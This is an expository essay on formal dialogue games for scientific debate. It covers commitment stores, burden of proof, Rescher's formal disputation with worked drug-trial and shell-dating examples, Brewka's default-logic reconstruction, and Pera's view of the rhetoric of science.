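# Formal dialogue games for scientific debate

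## What is a dialogue game, and what does it record?

A dialogue game is a set of rules for conducting an argument. The rules fix which moves participants may make and when, how each move changes the positions a participant has publicly taken, and how the exchange ends. It is a game only in that players take turns and must follow the rules. Philosophers developed the modern kind around 1970, at first to explain what is wrong with certain bad arguments. In the 1990s computer scientists began using it to model legal procedure, and later to let software agents argue with one another.

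Scientific debate is an obvious candidate for this kind of model. A researcher makes a claim, a colleague asks for evidence or points to a flaw, and the researcher answers or concedes. Most claims that survive this are still defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept them on the arguments available now, but a later argument may overturn them. A dialogue game records exactly what each participant has publicly committed to at each point, and who still has to give a reason.

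Prakken (2006) explains in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* that a dialogue game gives the conditions under which an utterance is appropriate, whereas logic gives the conditions under which a proposition is true. An utterance is appropriate if it helps the dialogue toward its goal. "The drug works" may be true but inappropriate, because the speaker must first answer some other question.

### The parts of a game

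Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, wrote a general specification of persuasion dialogue, meant to fit the many systems already published. The goal of a persuasion dialogue is to resolve an initial conflict of opinion. Other types, such as negotiation and inquiry, have the same basic parts but different goals.

Each participant is a proponent of the claim, who has a positive view of it, an opponent, who doubts it, or a neutral third party. An opponent need not think the claim is false. This matters in science, where a referee can reject an argument without having a view on whether its conclusion is true.

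The participants use two languages. A topic language contains the propositions in dispute, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", and a communication language contains the moves, such as claim, challenge and concede. One participant can claim a proposition and another can challenge or concede it without changing the proposition itself. The game also has a logic for checking whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and it may have a context, a fixed body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a courtroom.

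The protocol is the set of rules for which moves are allowed at each point. If a dialogue *d* is a sequence of moves m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, the protocol is a function P that takes the context K and the dialogue so far and returns P(K, *d*), the set of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. Protocols differ in how much they restrict players. Some end a player's turn after one move, while others let a player concede one point and attack another in the same turn. Some allow only one reply to each move, while others let a player return later and try a different reply.

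Effect rules update the record of each participant's commitments. For each participant *a*, the set Cₐ(*d*) contains everything *a* is committed to after dialogue *d*. Prakken requires that the new set depend only on the latest move and on the commitments just before it, so updating the record doesn't require rereading the transcript.

Finally, outcome rules determine who has won. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the players' commitments. With two players, the proponent wins once the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins once the proponent retracts it. In other games a third party can decide the outcome. For example, a court may convict a suspect who maintains innocence to the end.

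The rules determine what a player may do, but they don't cover skill, so a player who makes only legal moves can still play badly.

### Why the record holds commitments and not beliefs

A commitment is a position that a participant has publicly taken on. Each participant has a commitment store, a running list of their commitments that every participant can inspect. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. In his account, as Wells and Reed (2012) describe it in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, a speaker takes on a commitment by making a statement or agreeing to someone else's, whether or not the speaker believes it.

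Prakken gives the example of a guilty defendant who pleads innocence. The defendant is committed to the plea despite knowing it is false. Conversely, a scientist may privately be sure of a result but decline to say so in print, in which case there is no commitment for others to challenge.

Leaving belief out lets anyone with the transcript check whether a player has kept to the rules, which would be impossible if the rules depended on what players privately think. Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on Hamblin, contrast this approach with the more usual picture of rationality, in which a single agent updates private beliefs and acts on private desires. They also admit that attempts to draw a precise and widely accepted line between commitment and belief have failed, mainly because nobody agrees on what belief is. A dialogue game doesn't need that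 line, only a rule that nothing except moves can change the commitment store.

Some systems for software agents do take belief into account, and forbid an agent to assert a proposition unless its own beliefs supply an argument for it. Prakken describes an open disagreement about whether a protocol should enforce only coherent conversation or also the rationality of the participants. If it enforces rationality, more can be proved about how dialogues turn out, but an outsider can no longer tell from the transcript alone whether a move was legal. The beliefs of human scientists cannot be inspected, so for them only the coherence requirement seems enforceable.

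The effects of the standard moves are simple. In the table, *p* is any proposition and S is a set of premises.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | adds *p* | challenge *p*, concede *p*, claim not-*p* |
| Challenge *p* ("why *p*?") | none | argue for *p*, retract *p* |
| Concede *p* | adds *p* | none |
| Retract *p* | removes *p* | none |
| Argue *p* since S | adds at least the premises in S | challenge or concede a premise; in some systems, a counterargument |

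A challenge gives the challenger nothing to defend, since it asks for reasons without asserting the opposite. Retraction also differs from denial. As Wells and Reed point out, retracting *p* only removes it from the speaker's commitments, while denying *p* adds a contrary commitment that the speaker may have to defend.

The last row includes the words "at least" because some systems add the conclusion along with the premises, and some add the conditional "if S, then *p*". In Hamblin's system, as Pavlova (2017) describes it in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, a statement normally goes into the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, and a hearer who disagrees has to act to remove it. Most later designers dropped this rule. It would be awkward for science, because every reader who had not yet written a reply would count as agreeing.

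The replies in the table are often described as a duty to defend a claim with reasons when challenged, or else give it up. This is the burden of proof in its simplest form. Prakken warns that it is an obligation only in a loose sense, because some protocols let a player postpone an answer or ignore a challenge that has become irrelevant. Strictly, a player only has to make some legal move when it is their turn.

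### A worked exchange

Suppose an Advocate and a Critic are arguing about an invented drug. Four propositions come up:

- *lowers*: the drug lowers blood pressure.
- *fell*: in a trial, patients on the drug ended with lower readings than patients without it.
- *unblinded*: the trial was not blinded, and the nurses who took the readings knew which patients were on the drug.
- *no support*: in this case, *fell* is not a good reason to accept *lowers*.

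The game below uses the version of the rules in which an argument adds both its premises and its conclusion to the speaker's store. Both players' stores start empty.

| Move | Advocate's store | Critic's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advocate claims *lowers* | *lowers* | empty |
| 2. Critic challenges *lowers* | *lowers* | empty |
| 3. Advocate argues *lowers* since *fell* | *lowers*, *fell* | empty |
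| 4. Critic concedes *fell* | *lowers*, *fell* | *fell* |
| 5. Critic argues *no support* since *unblinded* | *lowers*, *fell* | *fell*, *unblinded*, *no support* |
| 6. Advocate concedes *unblinded* | *lowers*, *fell*, *unblinded* | *fell*, *unblinded*, *no support* |
| 7. Advocate retracts *lowers* | *fell*, *unblinded* | *fell*, *unblinded*, *no support* |

Under the rules for pure persuasion, the Critic has won because the Advocate has retracted the main claim. In their final stores, the two players agree about everything that happened in the trial. Neither has "the drug does not lower blood pressure" in store or has argued for it. The Critic has defeated an argument, and whether the drug lowers blood pressure is an open question again.

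Instead of giving in at move 7, the Advocate could have stood by the concession of *unblinded* and argued that the nurses had taken the readings with a machine that stored each figure automatically, so they had no chance to alter the numbers. The Advocate's store would then still have contained *lowers*, and the Critic would have had to respond.

Move 5 is an inference attack, an argument that the premises, even if true, do not support the conclusion in this case. The Critic accepts that the readings were lower but denies that this is much evidence about the drug, because nurses who expect lower readings may round the figures down.

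The Critic could instead have attacked the conclusion directly. Suppose a larger trial had found no difference between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. An argument from that result to "the drug does not lower blood pressure" is a rebuttal, an argument for the negation of another argument's conclusion. A rebuttal demands more of the Critic because it puts *not lowers* into the Critic's own store. The Critic then has to defend a view about the drug, whereas move 5 required only a view about the trial.

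The Critic might instead have had evidence that a clerk had swapped the two groups' labels, so that the patients on the drug actually had the higher readings. An argument from the swap to *not fell* is a premise attack, which is an argument for the negation of another argument's premise. A Critic who plans to make this attack should not make move 4, because conceding *fell* and then arguing for its negation makes the Critic's store inconsistent. Some protocols forbid this, while others let the opposing player demand that the Critic resolve the inconsistency.

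The word "undercut" has two meanings in the technical literature. John Pollock, the philosopher who made the distinction between rebutting and undercutting well known, used it for inference attacks, and Prakken does the same. In Prakken's running example, one speaker argues that a car is unsafe because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. The other agrees that the newspapers reported this but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, which is an undercut in Pollock's sense. The computer scientists Leila Amgoud, Nicolas Maudet and Simon Parsons use "undercut" for a premise attack, as do Peter McBurney and Parsons in their work on disputes about carcinogens. The word therefore refers to move 5 in one group of papers and to the argument about swapped labels in the other.

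### Where the idea came from

Rule-governed disputation is much older than the commitment store. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, students of logic learned a format called *obligationes*, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*. An opponent posits a proposition, typically a false one, and a respondent agrees to treat it as granted. The opponent then puts forward further propositions, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. Under Walter Burley's rules, the respondent must concede whatever follows from the posited proposition and the earlier answers, deny whatever conflicts with them, and otherwise answer from actual knowledge. Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the next proposition is that Atlanta lies south of the Mason–Dixon Line, which runs along Pennsylvania's southern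 border, the respondent concedes it as a known fact and must then also concede that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. If the opponent puts the same two propositions in the reverse order, the respondent must deny both. Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, reads the exercise as a contest in which the respondent loses by conceding a contradictory set and wins by staying consistent until time runs out.

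Hamblin, a former student of Karl Popper who taught at the University of New South Wales, revived the approach in the book *Fallacies* (1970) and the paper "Mathematical models of dialogue" (1971). Hamblin wanted to address a gap in logic, which teaching notes on the book from McMaster University illustrate with begging the question. The argument "*p*, therefore *p*" is formally valid, and it is a fallacy only when someone offers it to a person who has just asked for a reason to accept *p*. Hamblin therefore studied the dialogue itself. One of the games in the book is a version of the medieval exercise, with a single store for the respondent and no way to retract anything. Pavlova considers it a poor copy, partly because the respondent can no longer answer "I doubt it". The system that later writers built on gives each player a store and lets both players retract.

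The 1971 paper put the matter more abstractly. Mackenzie (2011), recalling Hamblin's seminar as a member in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, describes the task as picking out the legal dialogues from all possible ones. The rule that questions must be answered then becomes a statement about sequences: a question can be the second-last event of a legal dialogue only if the last event is another participant's answer to it. "I'm not sure" counts as an answer. Hamblin recognised that such systems did not describe real debate. Their rules were, in a phrase Mackenzie quotes, "precise but not necessarily realistic", and their value depended on whether they helped people understand actual discussions.

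### Why defeasible claims suit a game

Some dialogue games don't involve defeasible claims. In the tradition that Paul Lorenzen founded, which Krabbe (1982) develops in *Studies in Dialogical Logic*, a formula is valid if its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy serves as a proof, so once someone has found one, nobody needs to play the game.

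The Advocate has nothing like that. In deductive logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, but in the drug trial, the new premise at move 5 removes the support for *lowers* even though *fell* remains true. Suppose the exchange were deductive, and arguing also committed the Advocate to "if *fell*, then *lowers*". After withdrawing *lowers* at move 7, the Advocate would still be committed to *fell* and to the conditional, which together imply *lowers*. The Advocate would have to withdraw the conditional as well, despite having meant only that results like this one are usually a good sign.

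A one-off proof of *lowers* would have to rule out an open-ended list of flaws in advance, such as unblinded nurses, swapped labels, faulty cuffs and patients who dropped out. In a game, the Advocate can offer a positive reason and leave the Critic to find an exception that applies. The claim then stands relative to the arguments people have made, which is usually about as much as a scientist can say for it. The McMaster University notes attribute to Hamblin the view that no argument ever settles a dispute once and for all.

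Nonmonotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, can calculate which conclusions survive once all the arguments have been collected. They do not explain how the arguments came to be there, whose job it was to produce them, or when to stop waiting for more. Dialogue games and nonmonotonic logics can be combined. In some of the systems that Prakken surveys, a nonmonotonic logic helps to determine the winner by checking whether the topic follows from what the players have jointly committed themselves to.

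Relying on a game also has drawbacks. A claim may stand only because the Critic missed a flaw that a better critic would have found. The exchange may also never finish. Prakken notes that endless challenging is often possible if players can draw their premises from anywhere. The Critic asks why *p*, the Advocate answers *q*, the Critic asks why *q*, and every move is legal. The Critic can keep this up without adding anything to its own commitment store, while the Advocate takes on a new commitment with each reply.

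## How does Rescher's formal disputation treat a claim and its exceptions?

Nicholas Rescher designed a dialogue game around claims that ordinarily hold but have exceptions. Rescher (1977), in *Dialectics*, opens a theory of knowledge with this game. The book argues against Descartes, or at least against starting from a lone thinker who asks "How can I be certain?" Rescher thought that standards of evidence come from people's attempts to convince one another, and that this question obscures their origin. Johnson and Blair (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on Rescher, describe the model as a revival of scholastic disputation. They consider Rescher's work of the 1970s as important to the study of everyday argument as Hamblin's *Fallacies*.

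In Rescher's game, a proponent defends a thesis, an opponent challenges it, and a determiner acts as referee or judge. The game centers on which player must give the next reason, whereas Hamblin's games track what each player is committed to.

### Moves and countermoves

There are three basic moves, which Robert Pinto's 1978 review of *Dialectics* sets out:

- A categorical assertion states that P is the case. Only the proponent may make one.
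- A cautious assertion states that P is the case for all that the other side has shown. Only the opponent may make one.
- A provisoed assertion states that P ordinarily holds, provided that Q. Either side may make one, but only together with an assertion of Q, which is categorical if it comes from the proponent and cautious if it comes from the opponent.

The opponent never has to assert that anything is true. They can challenge a claim P by saying "Not-P, for all you have shown." They can also bring up a new fact without asserting that it is true, and the proponent still has to deal with it.

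Goodwin (1992), in *The Dialectic of Second-Order Distinctions*, writes a provisoed assertion as P:Q and reads it as "P because of Q". Pinto's wording is weaker, since "P ordinarily holds, provided that Q" leaves open whether Q is true. The readings agree if Goodwin's "because" covers the whole move, including the assertion of Q that has to come with it. If P:Q stands for the connection alone, the basic moves combine into replies like these:

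| Latest move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Proponent asserts P | Denial: "not-P, for all you have shown". Provisoed denial: not-P:Q, with Q asserted cautiously |
| Opponent denies P | Provisoed assertion: P:Q, with Q asserted categorically |
| Proponent offers P:Q and Q | Denial of Q. Distinction: not-P:(Q and R), with R asserted cautiously |
| Opponent draws a distinction using R | Denial of R, with a reason. Further distinction: P:(Q and R and S), with S asserted categorically |

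In Rescher's formal disputation, the opponent raises an exception by making a distinction. In Goodwin's example, someone claims to know that this is a human hand because the senses show it directly. The opponent agrees that the senses provide this evidence but replies that such evidence is quite often deceptive. Goodwin describes this strategy as "yes, but". The opponent grants the evidence, Q, and adds an exception, R, to try to separate Q from the conclusion it supported. This works only if R matters more than Q. Otherwise, the opponent has only divided the topic into two parts.

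The hand example also shows a weakness in the notation. Written out in full, the distinction is the claim that when the senses report a hand, and such reports are often deceptive, the thing is ordinarily not a hand, which nobody believes. That the senses sometimes deceive is a reason to doubt the evidence, not a reason to think the object is something else. Goodwin's own paraphrase, "you can't really support this claim", is also about support. The notation therefore does not separate two replies that Pollock distinguished, a rebuttal that draws on more specific information and an inference attack. In this notation, the complaint about unblinded nurses in the drug trial would become the silly claim that drugs tested by unblinded nurses ordinarily don't work. The opponent can instead reply "not-P, for all you have shown", but that reply does not record why Q no longer supports P.

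### Why "ordinarily" does not prove anything

A strict conditional, "if Q, then P", implies "if Q and R, then P", whatever R is. P:Q has no such implication.

In *Response*, a set of replies to critics, Rescher (1992) gives an example that shows why a speaker can't detach the conclusion from a claim about what is ordinarily so, as they could with a strict conditional. Spanish does not use the letter W, yet *whisky* and *windsurfista* occur in Spanish. Rescher's solution is to distinguish indigenous words from loan words. In the game's terms, a Spanish word ordinarily has no W, while a Spanish word borrowed from an English word spelled with W ordinarily has one. Both generalisations are acceptable, but if a speaker could detach their conclusions, the first would prove that *whisky* has no W and the second that it has one.

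Together, Q and P:Q (P ordinarily holds given Q) support P provisionally but do not prove it. Likewise, a proponent who supports P with Q, and then Q with S, has not shown that P ordinarily holds given S, because the cases in which S holds may be the exceptions where Q holds but P does not.

According to Pinto, Rescher argues that dialectical reasoning leaves orthodox logic intact, even though this treatment looks like a departure from it. The headings of the book's fourth chapter refer to abandoning the law of contradiction, the rule that a contradiction implies everything, the law of excluded middle and the law of double negation. The cautious assertion makes it easier to see how orthodox logic could remain intact. Before anybody has produced any evidence, "P, for all you have shown" and "not-P, for all you have shown" are both correct. They don't contradict each other, because each describes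 the state of the argument. Likewise, a dispute can end with neither P nor not-P established, even though one of them is true.

### Dating a shell

Suppose an archaeologist claims that a shell from a dry lake bed is 2,000 years old, give or take a century. Radiocarbon dating measures how much radioactive carbon is left in something that was once alive, and the less there is, the older the thing appears. Limestone is so old that its radioactive carbon has decayed. An animal that builds its shell from carbon dissolved out of limestone therefore starts with too little radioactive carbon, and its shell looks older than it is. Laboratories can allow for this by testing shells of known age from the same lake.

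Five propositions come up in the dispute:

- *old*: the shell is about 2,000 years old.
- *reading*: the laboratory's published radiocarbon date is 2,000 years.
- *limestone*: the water feeding the lake ran over limestone.
- *corrected*: the published date already allows for the limestone.
- *report*: the laboratory's report lists the shells of known age and the amount it subtracted.

| Move | Who owes the next reason |
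|---|---|
| 1. Proponent asserts *old* | Proponent, if anyone asks |
| 2. Opponent: "not *old*, for all you have shown" | Proponent |
| 3. Proponent asserts *reading*; given *reading*, ordinarily *old* | Opponent |
| 4. Opponent accepts *reading*; given *reading* and *limestone*, ordinarily not *old*; and *limestone* holds, for all you have shown | Proponent |
| 5. Proponent accepts *limestone* and asserts *corrected*; given *reading*, *limestone* and *corrected*, ordinarily *old* | Opponent |
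| 6. Opponent: "not *corrected*, for all you have shown" | Proponent |
| 7. Proponent asserts *report*; given *report*, ordinarily *corrected* | Opponent |

Pinto notes that Rescher takes the idea of burden of proof from the law, where it covers two obligations. The prosecution must prove guilt, and it keeps that obligation for the whole trial. Once the prosecution has produced enough evidence to convict, the defence must reply or expect to lose. The right-hand column tracks only the obligation to reply, which passes from one side to the other at nearly every move. The proponent has the obligation to establish *old* throughout.

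In this example the exception does support the opposite conclusion. An uncorrected date of 2,000 years from limestone water is a good reason to think that the shell is younger, so the opponent's distinction at move 4 is accurate as written. At move 5 the proponent uses the same kind of move against the opponent, granting everything said so far but adding a condition under which the connection the opponent relied on, though it usually holds, fails. After move 7 the opponent may ask whether the shells of known age really came from the same lake. If neither side adds anything, *old* stands, although nobody has proved it.

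Move 4 required very little of the opponent, who asserted *limestone* only cautiously. The opponent could just as legitimately have said that, for all the proponent had shown, the laboratory mixed up its samples or a visitor dropped the shell there last summer. If each of these possibilities shifts the burden of proof back to the proponent, the proponent can never finish. Rescher saw this problem, and he ends the second chapter of *Dialectics* with a section on why rational controversy needs a way to terminate. He uses presumption to end it.

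### Presumption and plausibility

A presumption is a position that stands until someone gives a reason against it. Pinto says, roughly, that establishing a presumption means shifting the burden of proof. In *Response*, Rescher describes a presumption that matters a good deal for exceptions. It lets people suppose that a case is normal unless something specific indicates otherwise. On this account, "John is a human being, so John has one head" is not a fallacy, because the presumption supplies the missing premise that John is a normal human being.

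In the shell example, *reading* stands until the opponent points to something specific about this lake or this laboratory, such as a geological map showing limestone upstream. The mere possibility of limestone is not enough. This conflicts somewhat with the rules for the moves, because a cautious assertion requires no evidence, whereas the presumption of normality seems to require some before an exception deserves an answer. Someone has to decide which exceptions are serious, and the determiner is the obvious choice. But Walton points out in his 1980 review of *Dialectics* that Rescher introduces this third party on page 4 and makes very little use of it afterwards.

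Once both sides have given reasons, Rescher gives the presumption to the more plausible position. A reviewer signing as A.S.C., who covers *Dialectics* together with Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), quotes the distinction between plausibility and probability: a claim's plausibility ranking depends on the standing of the sources or principles behind it, while its probability depends on the content of the supporting considerations. Suppose a geological survey reports limestone upstream of the lake, while a local farmer remembers only sandstone. The survey's claim ranks higher because of who made it. The survey's map also contains hundreds of details, and the chance that all of them are right may be quite low, but this doesn't lower its rank.

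Principles can make a claim more plausible, as can the standing of its sources. Goodwin lists simplicity, completeness, directness, regularity, uniformity, distinctness and normalcy among the principles Rescher recognises. In the hand example, the original claim appeals to directness, and the reply appeals to consistency, since the senses also present a straight oar as bent when it is in water. The dispute is then about which principle is more pertinent to the case.

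Under Rescher's rule, a conclusion entailed by a set of mutually consistent statements is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. Probability works differently, because two statements that are each 90% likely may be only 81% likely to be true together. Douglas Walton objected that there may be good evidence that a man called Jones is under five feet tall and other good evidence that he plays basketball for the Los Angeles Lakers, but it is not plausible that both are true. Rescher replied that one has to assess each premise against all the evidence, and that someone who has seen all of it will no longer find both premises highly plausible. This reply seems right, and it means the determiner can't score the moves one at a time and add up the results. In the shell dispute, learning about *limestone* leaves *reading* as well supported as before but changes how much *reading* counts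 as evidence.

However, the rule covers only entailments, so it doesn't determine how much plausibility *old* gets from *reading* in a provisoed assertion, where the connection between them holds only ordinarily. Walton suggested giving the rule of inference its own plausibility, between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by the plausibility of the premise. Rescher objected by considering two extreme rules. "From P, infer Q", for any P and Q, is worthless and scores 0, so by multiplication every statement Q scores 0. "From P, infer that either Q or not-Q" can't go wrong and scores 1, so "either Q or not-Q" is as plausible as P. But "either Q or not-Q" is certain, so every P must be certain too. Every statement then scores both 0 and 1. Rescher concluded that nobody can assign plausibility to a rule without looking at the propositions it is applied to.

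Walton could avoid the contradiction by taking the product to measure only how much support one argument contributes. A worthless rule then contributes nothing, and "either Q or not-Q" gets its certainty from elsewhere. But Rescher's conclusion, if correct, also creates a problem for his own game. The game consists largely of provisoed assertions, and if these have no plausibility apart from the case in hand, the determiner has no general method for weighing them.

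### One person in all three roles

In most research, one person works alone with the data to decide what to believe. Rescher extends the game to this situation in his third chapter and calls it "unilateral dialectics". A single inquirer puts forward a thesis, looks for the strongest objections, answers those they can, and then judges the result. Rescher calls this an evidential cost-benefit analysis and argues that it has the same structure as a dispute between two people. The archaeologist could have made all seven moves alone by asking what might make a radiocarbon date wrong, remembering limestone, and checking the laboratory's report.

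It may seem odd that Rescher's book, written against Descartes' lone thinker, also has a person reasoning alone. Rescher's thinker is supposed to differ by applying a community's standards and asking what would satisfy other people. This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. An archaeologist who badly wants the shell to be 2,000 years old will probably think of fewer exceptions than a rival would, and the structure of the argument won't reveal the missing ones.

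In *Response*, Rescher contrasts two ways of forming beliefs. An "ampliative" inquirer starts from a small stock of secure truths and deduces more from them. A "reductive" inquirer starts with too many plausible candidates, some of which conflict, and eliminates candidates to reach "the most defensible position" among the alternatives. Dialectical argument suits the reductive inquirer, who examines the same issues from several directions to find weak spots.

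This suits cases in which several kinds of evidence bear on one claim. Johnson and Blair recall Rescher saying in a 1982 talk that some arguments are like chains, which fail if any link fails, while others are like ropes, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres. The shell's age might rest on the radiocarbon date, on coins found in the same layer, and on the style of pottery nearby. If the opponent discredits the radiocarbon date, the proponent can bring up the coins, and the burden of reply shifts again. The moves don't determine how strongly three moderately good lines of evidence support the claim together. That depends on the judgement of plausibility, and the rule about the least plausible premise gives little help here because each line of evidence supports the conclusion without entailing it.

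### What Rescher claims for science

The final chapter of *Dialectics* presents a disputational model of scientific inquiry. Its sections cover presumptions in science, the significance of the history of science as evidence, the choice between confirmationism and falsificationism, and the communal side of research. Pinto claims only that the chapter illustrates several ways in which the model "shows promise" for understanding science. The section headings refer to general topics rather than particular controversies, so the case for the model has to rest on how well it fits familiar features of research.

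Rescher's model fits some of these topics well. Confirmationists hold that evidence can support a theory, while falsificationists, following Karl Popper, hold that tests can only refute one. A disputation has room for both activities, since the proponent looks for support and the opponent looks for exceptions. The model also makes refutation less final than Popper's slogan suggests. The opponent presents a contrary observation as a provisoed denial, and the proponent may answer it with a distinction, for example that the instrument was faulty.

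That raises Popper's worry that a determined proponent can save any theory in this way. Rescher at least identifies the problem in his later remarks on distinctions. According to *Response*, distinctions can be real or spurious, general or ad hoc, effective or ineffective. The correction for limestone is general, because it applies to every shell from that lake and laboratories can test it on shells of known age. A correction that the archaeologist invented for this one shell would be ad hoc. But the three moves are the same in both cases, so whoever judges the dispute has to decide whether a correction is general or ad hoc.

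Presumption also helps to explain why scientists don't reopen every question at once. A method with a long record of success earns a presumption in favour of its next result, and this is one clear way the history of science can count as evidence. A newcomer who disputes the method has to give a reason. Some people will dislike how conservative this is, but the presumption is only a starting position, and one good exception can remove it.

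### Disputing the connection itself

At move 3 the proponent relied on the claim that a thing with a radiocarbon date of 2,000 years is ordinarily about that old. No countermove allows the opponent to deny this claim. The opponent may deny *reading*, or draw a distinction by accepting *reading* and adding a condition under which the connection between date and age fails. A distinction makes this shell an exception and leaves the connection unchallenged in all other cases.

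Scientists often dispute the connection between evidence and claim. When Willard Libby and colleagues introduced radiocarbon dating in the late 1940s, the main question was whether its readings were ordinarily right. They tested this by dating wood from Egyptian tombs whose age historians already knew. A sceptic limited to Rescher's countermoves would have had to accept the method in general and look for a flaw in each date separately.

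The simplest repair is to hold a second disputation. "Radiocarbon dates are ordinarily right" becomes the thesis, Libby becomes the proponent, and the Egyptian wood becomes the evidence. This works, but the evidence then rests on a further connection, between agreement on some Egyptian samples and reliability elsewhere, which someone could dispute in a third disputation. Goodwin's paper makes a related extension by adding "second-order" distinctions, which let a player challenge an earlier distinction, for instance by arguing that it only seemed relevant. With either extension, the players argue about the rules of evidence as well as the facts, and the determiner has to rule on both.

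### Where the judge's standard comes from

The determiner needs a ranking of sources and principles that both disputants accept, or the verdict will persuade only one of them. Pinto quotes Rescher calling a shared procedure for assessing plausibility one of the "crucial presuppositions of rationality". According to Goodwin, communities establish and test what counts as plausible through earlier arguments. A distinction that a community accepts in one argument can therefore change who has the presumption in later ones.

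The community supplies the standard, but a community can have bad standards, and Rescher devotes three chapters to whether the usual ones are justified. He argues on pragmatic and evolutionary grounds that these standards have survived because inquiry that followed them has served people's purposes. The philosopher Harvey Siegel thought Rescher's wider defence of reason was inconsistent, because Rescher had said that no purely theoretical defence of rationality is possible, but also that the only defence worth asking for is a rational one, which looks like a purely theoretical point. In *Response*, Rescher says that this point shows only that people can do no better than reason. Reason might still not work, and only success in practice can show that it does.

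Someone has to judge the success, and that requires weighing evidence by some standard. In practice, scientists often handle this problem by testing one method against another, as Libby's group tested radiocarbon against the historians' dates. They can't test all methods at once, but they seldom need to. This is harder when two camps rank the sources differently, so that one trusts the laboratory over the excavation and the other does the reverse. Rescher's moves give the determiner no way to choose between them, and appealing to what the community accepts doesn't help when the community is divided. Marcello Pera, a philosopher of science, later treated the third role in the debate differently, making nature and the scientific community parties to the debate.

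### Brewka's reconstruction

Rescher wrote before there was a standard logic for rules with exceptions. His book explains how players use provisoed assertions, but not exactly what follows from a set of them together with the facts, which a judge would need to know. In 1994 the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka addressed this gap in *A Logical Reconstruction of Rescher's Theory of Formal Disputation Based on Default Logic*. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, adds default rules to ordinary logic. A default rule permits a conclusion when its premise is established and the conclusion is consistent with everything else accepted.

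Provisoed assertions translate naturally into defaults. Move 3 becomes "if *reading* is established and *old* is consistent with what is accepted, conclude *old*". When only *reading* is established, *old* follows.

The translation needs care at move 4, which adds the fact *limestone* and a default from *reading* and *limestone* to not *old*. Both defaults now have their premises, but applying either one makes the other's conclusion inconsistent with what is accepted. Reiter's logic therefore gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, one containing *old* and the other containing not *old*. This is wrong for Rescher's game, where the distinction is supposed to defeat the assertion.

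One remedy is to write the exception into the first default, so that it applies only if the absence of limestone is also consistent with what is accepted. The proponent would then have to list every exception in advance, which a dialogue was meant to make unnecessary. Another remedy is to give precedence to the more specific default, the one that takes more of the case into account. At move 4, the default that uses *reading* and *limestone* takes precedence over the one that uses *reading* alone. At move 5, the default that also uses *corrected* takes precedence over both, and *old* is again the conclusion. No one has to foresee the exceptions, and the determiner can calculate what follows after each move. This calculation is a first step towards the formal tests that later writers proposed for when a claim is settled.

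This kind of calculation takes both the ranking of sources and the defaults as given. If the opponent had denied at move 4 that radiocarbon dates are ordinarily right, the determiner would have had to decide whether to admit the first default before calculating anything.

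## Why did Pera make nature and the scientific community parties to the debate?

The judge in Rescher's game needs a standard for weighing evidence. If science had one precise method that every scientist had to follow, the judge could check whether the proponent had followed it. Marcello Pera, a philosopher at the University of Pisa, argued in *The Discourses of Science* (1994) that there is no such method, but that science is still rational because of the quality of the arguments scientists use against one another.

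### The Cartesian syndrome

Pera's name for the assumption that science is rational only if it follows a universal method is the "Cartesian syndrome". According to da Silva (2015), in *Marcello Pera e a racionalidade retórica da ciência*, Pera traces it to a project with three theses:

- A precise and universal method separates science from every other intellectual discipline.
- Applying the method rigorously guarantees that science reaches its goal.
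- Without a method, science would not be a rational enterprise that produces knowledge.

On Pera's reading, Karl Popper accepted the third thesis and tried to state the method. Paul Feyerabend also accepted the thesis, but he found no method in the history of science and concluded that science is not rational. As da Silva notes, it is doubtful that Feyerabend held that view. Pera rejects the third thesis, so the failure to find a method matters less.

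Pera argues that the search will keep failing because a precise definition of the method excludes theories that everybody counts as good science, while one loose enough to include them no longer separates science from anything else. For example, a rule to drop any theory that conflicts with observation would have excluded Newton's theory of gravity, which for about sixty years seemed to give only half the observed rate for one of the Moon's motions. But an astrologer can follow a looser rule that only requires taking such conflicts seriously.

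Even a good rule leaves scientists with decisions to make. If the rule is to accept theories that a certain type of experiment confirms, someone still has to persuade colleagues that a particular experiment is of that type and that it confirms the theory. Other rules are vague. "Don't use ad hoc hypotheses" is sound advice, but people disagree about which hypotheses are ad hoc. The archaeologist's corrections in Rescher's game raised the same problem. Scientists also change their rules, and Pera thinks these changes are justified by better arguments, never by further rules.

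Pera calls the arguments that fill these gaps "rhetorical". The word covers any argument used in a debate to change an audience's beliefs, so even a deductive proof is rhetorical when its author uses it to persuade. It also covers the personal attacks, appeals to authority and ridicule that Pera found in debates involving Galileo, Darwin and modern cosmologists. He argued that these helped to discredit a rival hypothesis or justify a starting point. He therefore has to explain which arguments deserve to persuade people, or he ends up with the conclusion he attributes to Feyerabend.

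### Three parties

In Pera's model, an investigator proposes an explanation and tests it by experiment. Nature "replies" with the results. A sceptical scientific community interprets and debates these results, then decides for or against the explanation. McBurney and Parsons (2013), in *Risk Agoras*, emphasise that nature's replies are never direct or pure.

Nature "replies" only in a metaphorical sense, because an experiment produces a count, a trace or a reading, not a statement for or against a theory. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Labs, picked up a faint microwave hiss from every direction in the sky. They suspected the antenna and cleaned out the droppings of pigeons that had nested in it, but the hiss remained. Physicists at Princeton then told them it might be radiation left over from a hot early universe, an idea the Princeton group was already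 working on. Penzias and Wilson's 1965 paper reported the excess noise and left the explanation to a companion paper by the Princeton group.

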